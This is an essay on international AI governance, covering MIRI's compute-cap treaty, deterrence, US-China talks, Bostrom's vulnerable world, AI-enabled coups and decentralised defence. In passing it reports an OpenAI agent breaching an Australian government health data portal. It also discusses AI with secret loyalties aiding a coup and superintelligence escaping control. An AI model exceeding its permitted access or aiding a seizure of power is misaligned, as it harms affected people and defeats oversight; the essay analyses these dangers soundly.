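MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter than these proposals. It would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers knew how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

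The 2025 draft would work as follows:

1. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which can later admit other powerful states. A technical body coordinates the restrictions and the inspections.
2. The members ban any new training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
3. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The members also track every new chip from the factory.
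4. Owners move their chips to monitored sites. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips anywhere else, a collection worth about $500,000 in 2025.
5. Inspectors at these sites check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.
6. The members forbid research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. They check this through interviews and whistleblowers.
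7. Countries that refuse to join face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, the members disrupt the forbidden project.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing as the treaty would allow, and the thresholds in the American state laws are 100 times the level at which the treaty would ban training. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

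The rule about 16 chips fits these limits well. If each chip performs about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them need two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the banned level. Someone who hid ten groups of 16 could reach the banned level in about five months if the groups worked together efficiently. Inspectors would therefore have to find most of the hidden chips, but they could still enforce the limits if they missed a few.

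Each power could also monitor the other directly instead of trusting an international agency. The arms control agreements of 1972 are a good precedent, because in them the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to count the other's missiles. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. To check that, the draft relies at first on inspectors with continuing physical access, which Scher and colleagues admit could expose sensitive information.

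The research ban is the weakest part of the plan because research is harder to detect than hidden chips, which use electricity and leave sales records. A better training method may start as an idea in one person's head. The plan still needs the ban. If the tenfold fall in cost every two years came entirely from better methods, then four years from now a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could achieve what takes 10<sup>26</sup> today. Existing models can also help with AI research, so inspectors might have to monitor how people use the models the treaty lets them keep.

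In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They accept that it would give up useful AI, end the US lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. They support it because they believe that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. If the chance were 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters estimated, decades without the new medicines and other benefits that more advanced AI might bring would be much harder to justify.

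### Deterrence instead of agreement

States might restrain one another without a formal agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would have little reason to seek dominance through AI because they would expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to achieving it. Those rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

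Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in roughly this position. They want states to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities and clarifying how they would escalate. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Deterrence needs less trust than a treaty, and it can restrain a country that refuses to negotiate. But it would work differently for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons, because a state trying to prevent superintelligence has to attack first, perhaps on ambiguous evidence, rather than retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. If there are ten very large AI projects each year, and a 2 percent chance for each that a rival mistakes it for a bid for dominance and attacks, the chance of at least one mistaken attack each year is about 18 percent. Such an attack could start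 a war between nuclear powers.

Inspections would reduce such mistakes, so deterrence would work better alongside some of what MIRI proposes. The draft treaty also allows sabotage as a last resort, but its members would act under a common rule, after inspections and sanctions. Deterrence by itself is not an institutional solution because each state decides alone whether to act.

It also focuses on the wrong danger if the main problem is loss of control. A rival may leave an ordinary commercial project alone because it doesn't look like a bid for dominance, even though the project could go disastrously wrong. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on 22 November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

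### What treaties have achieved

The general record of treaties is discouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve treaties outside trade and finance.

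Most treaties could still be useful, because a study that compares members with non-members misses any benefit that reaches both, such as a norm that even non-members follow. Such a study also reveals little about a treaty that every country has joined, since there are no non-members to compare. But the review gives a strong reason to avoid an AI treaty that contains only promises.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and nearly every country has joined, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Members later spent years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared that they would expose its companies' secrets. Both objections would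 come up again in negotiations over AI data centres.

Chemical weapons were easier to bring under inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to military and industrial sites, and in 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. However, Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, so inspections of declared sites did not prevent all cheating.

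The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known successful international agreement of this kind. It has cut the use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer by about 99 percent, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close by around 2066. Every country in the United Nations has ratified it. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer members pay to phase them out. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes.

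Outsiders could also detect cheating. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. The ozone layer could absorb some damage from cheating, so the protocol could work without perfect compliance.

An agreement on AI could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and payments. Advanced chips, like ozone-depleting chemicals, come from a few producers, so a country that stayed outside the agreement could lose its supply. Substitutes would be harder to find. Manufacturers could replace the refrigerants in their products and keep their customers, but a company that stopped training better models would have no equally valuable product to sell. If a single violation could be fatal, the agreement would also have to catch cheaters before they succeeded.

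### Whether AI is harder to control than weapons

Dasdan argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that it compares poorly with all three in eight respects.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Sometimes possible | Possible | Impossible |
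| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Invisible software |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to act | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives for building it | Military | Military | Military and economic |

Governments that gave up biological weapons lost little, because those weapons were unreliable and they had others, but governments that held back AI could lose both military strength and economic growth. The same model can write software for a bank and for an army, so governments can't easily ban one use without the other. Time is also short. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 26 years after the American bomb project began in 1942, and many AI researchers expect human-level AI in less time than that.

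He is less convincing about verification. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity, which inspectors can look for, although the finished model is only a file that a thief or a cheat can copy unnoticed. The table also lists biological weapons as visible, even though the Soviet Union hid an enormous programme to develop them.

Dasdan puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars but cites DeepSeek's efficient training as evidence that newcomers can catch up. Belfield expects the largest training runs to require total investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Both could be right, because barriers to entry are falling for models of a given capability and rising at the frontier. A few governments can control the danger if it comes only from the most advanced models of the day, but if it begins at a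 fixed level of capability, more developers will reach that level each year.

Dasdan also measures the difficulty with a Tragedy Index, which is about 3,981 for advanced AI. If the developers discount the risk of extinction, the index falls to about 1,000, which he considers comparable to climate change and bank runs. This comparison undermines his pessimism. Many countries have largely prevented bank runs by insuring deposits, so a high score does not show that an institution cannot solve the problem.

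His practical example is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about limiting such weapons. It shows how quickly countries already at war abandon restraint. The example is less relevant to the United States and China, which are rivals but trade with each other and hold summits.

His comparison gives good reasons to think states will be less willing to limit AI than they were to limit earlier weapons. But it does not show that they would be unable to verify compliance with an agreement, at least while frontier training needs large data centres.

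### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and summarise research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and other groups discuss policy, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

These bodies perform the first task in Ho and colleagues' survey, building a common understanding. The panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Neither body covers military AI or can inspect a company or restrict a model. The panel's reports could still help with later negotiations, because states that distrust American or Chinese experts may accept findings from a group chosen by the United Nations.

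A stronger UN body is unlikely while the United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, opposes it. VOA reports that President Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States has been more willing to negotiate directly with China. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September summit they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments described the agreement in almost identical words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

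Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the United States and China would share methods for testing AI models and warn each other directly about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

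An incident channel depends on what companies tell their governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. The United States has no such federal law, only the new state laws. Even a company that wants to report incidents may not know that it should report one. OpenAI did not know this in the first days after the Hugging Face attack.

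The channel between Washington and Beijing would also exclude other countries. VOA mentions that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, but an agreement between the two governments would give Australia no right to a warning.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This could make an accidental war less likely. The public knows about the agreement mainly from a television interview with Bessent, and VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is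 enough. The agreement also doesn't limit how powerful an AI system either country may build.

Both leaders have spoken in favour of going further. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said they both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is hard to reconcile with his rejection of global regulation, unless he means that each country should make its own rules.

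Their governments acted more competitively. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and China objected. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thought China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up, which made it less willing to accept limits that would preserve the American lead.

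The US-China agreements so far do not include inspections, limits on training or penalties. The incident channel could still become a first step towards verification if the two governments learned through it to share technical information and to believe what they received. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, shortly before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

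## The dangers of strong institutions and the decentralised alternative

MIRI's draft treaty would let member countries inspect chips, forbid research and, as a last resort, sabotage a project in another country. An institution with those powers could do great harm if the wrong people ran it. Bostrom made the best-known argument for even stronger powers, but did not recommend them.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

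In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity hasn't yet drawn one to luck. Humanity can't put a ball back, because people can't un-invent a technology.

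In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess why. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a government that had lost a few cities might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot.

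The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
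- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of that size would justify drastic measures.

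He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain from destructive or very risky acts | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
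| 2b | Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 to 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated people would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody careless follows |

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence under type 2a. Preventing such a race requires control over a few companies and governments, not surveillance of everyone. This could change as training gets cheaper. If individuals could afford to train a model that could devastate civilisation, that would create a type 1 vulnerability.

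### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop inventing things, but he thinks a complete and permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. Slowing only the dangerous technologies gives people more time, but it is not a lasting solution if destruction stays easier than defence.

Another approach is to change people's motives. If one person in a million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, the world has 8,000 such people. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the type 1 risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving the pool of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed falls between the new pool size and the old one, a gap of about a third of a factor of ten. If the number could lie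 anywhere within a range of three to six factors of ten, each equally likely, it falls in that gap in 5 to 10 percent of cases.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion, which Bostrom puts at less than 1 percent of world GDP. It would have to cover every country if one attacker anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions. He compares a state that refused to join on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

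Waiting until the danger is obvious might not work, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a blogger could explain how to make a new weapon within days of the discovery behind it. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch the system fully on.

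He does not say that governments should do any of this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves most of the costs out of the paper and declines to judge whether the benefits outweigh them. In practice, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

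However, the argument does not require a legitimate government. Bostrom notes that the hypothesis allows for one superpower imposing the necessary controls on everyone else. Anyone who wants institutions to be accountable as well as effective needs a further argument.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), he wrote that he had yet to see data showing a rising trend in the harm that small groups can do with guns, germs, computers or other means. He also worried that policies designed for extreme and unlikely cases would be bad. His demand for data is a fair response to claims that the danger is already growing, but it is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, since a black ball could arrive without a trend leading up to it.

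### Totalitarianism that never ends

The economist Bryan Caplan regards a lasting world dictatorship as a catastrophe comparable to those that world government is supposed to prevent. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (quoted by Caplan on Econlib, 2008).

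The main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last long. Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Old leaders died, their successors were less committed, and people could see that life was better in freer countries. A world government would remove the last of these pressures because there would be no other countries to compare it with. Caplan therefore raised his estimate to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if it does not fall.

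The 25 percent risk is about 2.8 percent a century if spread evenly over the thousand years. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world government would have to lower other existential risks by nearly 3 percentage points a century to be worth having. On Ord's estimate of 10 percent for AI, preventing a third of the risk would be more than enough. On the AI experts' 3 percent, the government would have to prevent nearly all of it, and on the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, even preventing all of it would not be enough. Caplan admits that his figures involve guesswork, so this comparison mainly shows that the danger of tyranny could be as large as the danger from AI. The comparison is also about a world government, whereas an agency that inspects data centres would have far less power.

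80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring. A regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. 80,000 Hours considers this very difficult and ranks the problem below its top priorities. However, a world government would already have met the first condition, and advanced AI might help it meet the others, since an AI police force would not retire or lose faith in the regime.

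Even a democratic world government would lack an important safeguard. The Cato Institute article *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* points out that people harmed by its policies could not move to another country. At present, emigration protects some people from bad governments and gives the rest of the world evidence about which policies fail.

### How AI could help someone seize power

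A coup usually needs soldiers, officials and police to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could replace many of these people. They worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful models.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might be able to automate more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly raise its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. The article calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on very rapid technological progress.

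If this is even roughly right, tyranny is a danger even without strong public institutions, because a private company or a national project could use its lead in AI to rule the world. That weakens the libertarian case against global governance. It is also another reason for caution about a joint international project, since whoever gained control of the project would have no comparable rival. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI that helps with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies. These measures require institutions, but they don't require giving one institution control of everything.

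### Who decides what counts as a risk

Someone has to decide which dangers a powerful institution should prevent. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had both worked in academic research on existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group has been deciding this. They call the dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach", and object that it mixes the study of human extinction with a particular moral view about the value of a technologically advanced future. They want researchers to separate the two, draw on other fields of risk assessment and give the public more say over policy.

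If permanent technological stagnation is an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom believes, an institution charged with preventing such catastrophes could override a population that had freely chosen to stop inventing. Many people would consider that choice regrettable, or even wise, and would be appalled if an international agency prevented it.

Democratic control would make the choice of values more legitimate, but it would not establish how likely a disaster is. Voters may neglect dangers they have never seen, as Wiener argues, and a majority can vote for surveillance after a frightening attack. Cremer and Kemp's objection still applies to the present arrangement, where the managers of a few companies decide how much risk everyone else bears.

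### The trade-off between blocking danger and blocking abuse

An institution that can stop every dangerous project can usually stop harmless ones too, including those of its political opponents. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system. This would make both abuse and legitimate action harder.

Suppose five bodies each hold a key and decide independently. Each would approve a justified emergency action 95 percent of the time and an abusive one 20 percent of the time.

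| Approvals required | Justified action fails | Abuse succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | Almost never | 67% |
| Any three | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| All five | 23% | 0.03% |

Requiring three approvals looks like a reasonable compromise for most purposes. But even small failure rates matter a great deal if a single wrongly blocked action would end humanity and a single successful abuse would lead to permanent tyranny. The safeguard also depends on the key-holders being independent. If one government controls all five, abuse succeeds 20 percent of the time, however many approvals are required.

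Mistakes may be hard to reverse because nobody can observe the disasters an agency has prevented. If fifty years pass without a disaster, supporters will credit the agency and critics will say it was never necessary. States could make its powers expire unless they vote to renew them, but this would conflict with Ord's aim of keeping existential risk low for thousands of centuries.

Limiting an institution's powers protects against abuse better than promises of good behaviour do. An agency that can find and switch off large data centres has little need for cameras in people's homes. It could still favour one country's companies or give its own members a monopoly on advanced AI, but it would find it much harder to suppress dissent. Such limits work only while dangerous AI needs equipment that is easy to detect.

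### Resilience in place of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy, expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology. They argue against basing policy on a scenario in which superintelligence suddenly escapes control.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm where it would occur, limit the damage and recover. For example, a model that helps to write an email often cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Email filters and browsers are better placed to stop the fraud because they can detect the suspicious link. They also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because this creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to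 build defences.

Resilience works well against frauds, accidents and many cyberattacks, because people survive the first failures and learn from them. It works less well if attack takes far fewer resources than defence and each success is devastating. A defence that stopped 99 percent of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers would still let 80 through. Society could withstand 80 bank frauds, but not the loss of 80 cities. Resilience would also offer little protection against an AI that nobody could stop.

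The decentralised alternative also needs many institutions, including public health agencies, regulators and well-run companies. Because these are numerous and separate, a bad decision by one does less damage and others can see the result. The dispute with Bostrom is therefore about how centralised institutions should be and which dangers they should prepare for.

### Technology that favours defence

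Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants inventors to shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence. He set out this approach, which he calls d/acc (short for defensive acceleration), in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). It favours technologies that protect people without requiring a central authority to decide who deserves protection. For example, air filters and vaccines make pandemics less dangerous, secure software makes hacking harder, and cryptography lets people prove facts about themselves without revealing everything else. He thinks Switzerland's mountains have helped to keep it free and decentralised because they are easy to defend.

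Buterin's programme is differential technological development with a preference for decentralised tools. It addresses the problem of cheap attacks by making them harder or less harmful, and a future government could not use a defence such as an air filter to oppress people. But nobody knows whether a good defence exists against every attack, or whether inventors will find it in time. Much of the defensive technology is also a public good, so the programme would often need government or charitable money.

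Vitalik Buterin acknowledged in *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025) that defence might not arrive in time. He suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI and, if that was not enough, creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies each signed a new authorisation every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one company and spare another.

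That design avoids much of the danger of favouritism, because the power to stop all large-scale AI is less useful to a tyrant than the power to choose who may use it. But the design would still create a very strong international institution, and any one of the three bodies could halt the industry by withholding its signature. Chipmakers would also have to build the mechanism into their products before an emergency, which would probably take a law. So even a leading advocate of decentralisation thinks international control may be needed if defence falls too far behind.

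### Nielsen's fire code

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks most safety work focuses on the wrong thing. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer, whether people or machines wield it. A system that obeys its user perfectly could still help that user design a pathogen.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data, which made the model very bad at generating human viruses. But they also released the model and its training code, so Nielsen expects others could easily restore the missing knowledge with further training. Gene therapists would have a legitimate reason to do so, because they need viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system.

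Nielsen compares safeguards inside a model to making matches safe. Societies deal with fire mainly through fireproof materials, alarms, inspections and the fire code, rather than through safer matches. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or nearly 2 percent of its GDP. For biological dangers, the equivalent might include cleaner indoor air and better detection of pathogens. Nielsen notes that space in a high-security laboratory costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, which suggests that rich societies could afford much safer buildings if they had to.

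Companies provide some protection without being told to. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years, which Nielsen attributes to accidents being so expensive for the industry. He expects markets to do worse when harm appears slowly, as with asbestos, or falls on outsiders, as with pollution. He thinks many dangers from superintelligence will both appear slowly and fall on outsiders.

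The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, replies that institutions produce much of this market safety. Governments certify aircraft, investigate crashes and make companies pay for harm they could have prevented. The fire code is an even clearer example because it is law. Nielsen's comparison therefore supports having many local rules and inspectors over relying on AI developers alone.

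Fires are easier to manage than pandemics partly because they rarely spread far, so each town can set its own fire code and learn from its own fires. Protection from pandemics is closer to a weakest-link good, where everyone's safety depends on the least protected place. Buildings with clean air would protect their occupants wherever an outbreak began, but not people in countries that could not afford such buildings.

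Speed is another difficulty. Nielsen imagines all the technological problems of the twentieth century, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, arriving in 1901, with an equally hard set every year after that. He thinks such a world would eventually collapse, because institutions took decades to deal with the problems one by one. nescio13 is a little more hopeful, since countries managed several of those dangers at once despite their political conflicts. But they had time to learn, and a hundredfold acceleration would remove most of that time.

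Nielsen also accepts that protection usually requires surveillance, which gives the people who watch power over those they watch. He wants technical limits on that power so that nobody has to trust the authorities. For example, a company that makes DNA could check an order against a list of dangerous sequences while both stay encrypted. Nielsen says nobody yet knows how to build a whole system of this kind.

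### AI companies with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests a model much closer to existing arrangements than a world government. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the whole economy, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would set safety rules and could halt development until a company met them. It would also promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

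Foreign investors would profit if the project succeeded, so their governments might have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The model also relies on property law, which courts have applied for centuries, instead of an untested international body. Bostrom thinks governments could adopt it immediately. He has called it "basically the status quo", and said he was offering it for comparison, without great confidence that it is best.

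He argues that it would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the about 95.8 percent of the world's population who are not American. Nationalisation might exclude most Americans too. Harry Truman was vice-president while the Manhattan Project was under way, but did not learn about it until he became president.

Bostrom supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. It is about 0.96 if Americans share a national project equally and nobody else has a stake, and Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is modest, and these figures are a better guide to who would profit than to who would be in charge. He gives the example of a company with a billion ordinary shares that carry one vote each and 10 million founders' shares that carry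 1,000 each. The founders would receive about 1 percent of the profits and cast 91 percent of the votes.

Shared ownership might reduce rivalry between countries and spread the gains from AI. By itself, it would do nothing about a terrorist who misuses a model, an AI that escapes control, or a situation where attack is easier than defence. Those dangers would fall to the host government's regulations and any international agreements, which Bostrom calls the other half of the picture.

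The government is also most likely to break its promises when they matter most, because a company on the verge of AGI would be so valuable and so important to national security that the government would have strong reasons to take it over. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host government broke its word, but this would give thieves more places to attack and make inspection harder. He also concedes that a rival such as China might continue its own project even if it owned shares in the American one, because the United States could still refuse to sell it the most capable systems.

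Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 moved the industry slightly towards this model. It also had one benefit for safety, since the company disclosed its training delay in the prospectus. But Anthropic's new shareholders can gain from an early release as well as from a safe one, and most of the people who would bear the risk own no shares.

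## How effective altruists came to work on institutions

Effective altruism began as advice about personal giving. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill pledged as graduate students to give away most of their lifetime earnings. In 2011 MacAskill set up 80,000 Hours, which at first encouraged some graduates to become bankers and donate their salaries instead of working for charities.

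The advice was based on what would have happened if a person had chosen a different career. In his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill supposes that a doctor in a poor country saves the equivalent of 300 lives over a 40-year career. If she had not taken the job, another doctor probably would have, and would have saved most of the same people. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for mosquito nets over the same period saves about 580 lives, at $3,400 each, and nobody else would have given that money.

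### The institutional critique

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed the book that year in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*. She objected that this reasoning treats the world as fixed and looks for small improvements within it. MacAskill said little about the causes of poverty, such as debt, war, trade rules and the exploitation of labour. She wrote that the movement "doesn't try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it".

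Srinivasan also doubted that the movement's calculations would work for politics. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to stand for Parliament. About one in thirty politically ambitious students on her course had become MPs, and he put the expected value of her attempt at £8 million, which implies about £240 million if she succeeded. Such an estimate is possible because people know roughly what an MP does. Srinivasan asked how anyone could make one for an anti-capitalist revolution, which would produce a world nobody can describe.

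She conceded that effective altruists could in principle support such a revolution if it did the most good, and that some were already campaigning on immigration and factory farming. In *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a member of the movement called the review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in a while. According to Slate Star Codex's *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), many of the movement's leaders answered the general complaint by saying that they loved systemic change.

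In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Brian Berkey (2017) argues that effective altruists already have a reason to work on institutional reform if it would do more good than mosquito nets, because they think people should do whatever the evidence suggests will best promote the values at stake. A critic who disagrees would have to say that people should pursue reform even when it is likely to do less good, which Berkey finds implausible. He adds that because reform is slow, most of the people it helps will not be those who go without nets in the meantime.

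Berkey also points out that existential risk work and institutional reform both offer a low chance of a very large benefit, so effective altruists who support existential risk work should be open to institutional reform. He sees no clear reason for critics to insist on institutional reform while dismissing existential risk work, as Srinivasan did when she mocked the idea of funding AI research instead of bed nets.

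Berkey successfully defends effective altruism's principles, but Srinivasan had already accepted most of his argument. He does not show that effective altruists judge political work accurately when they compare it with other options.

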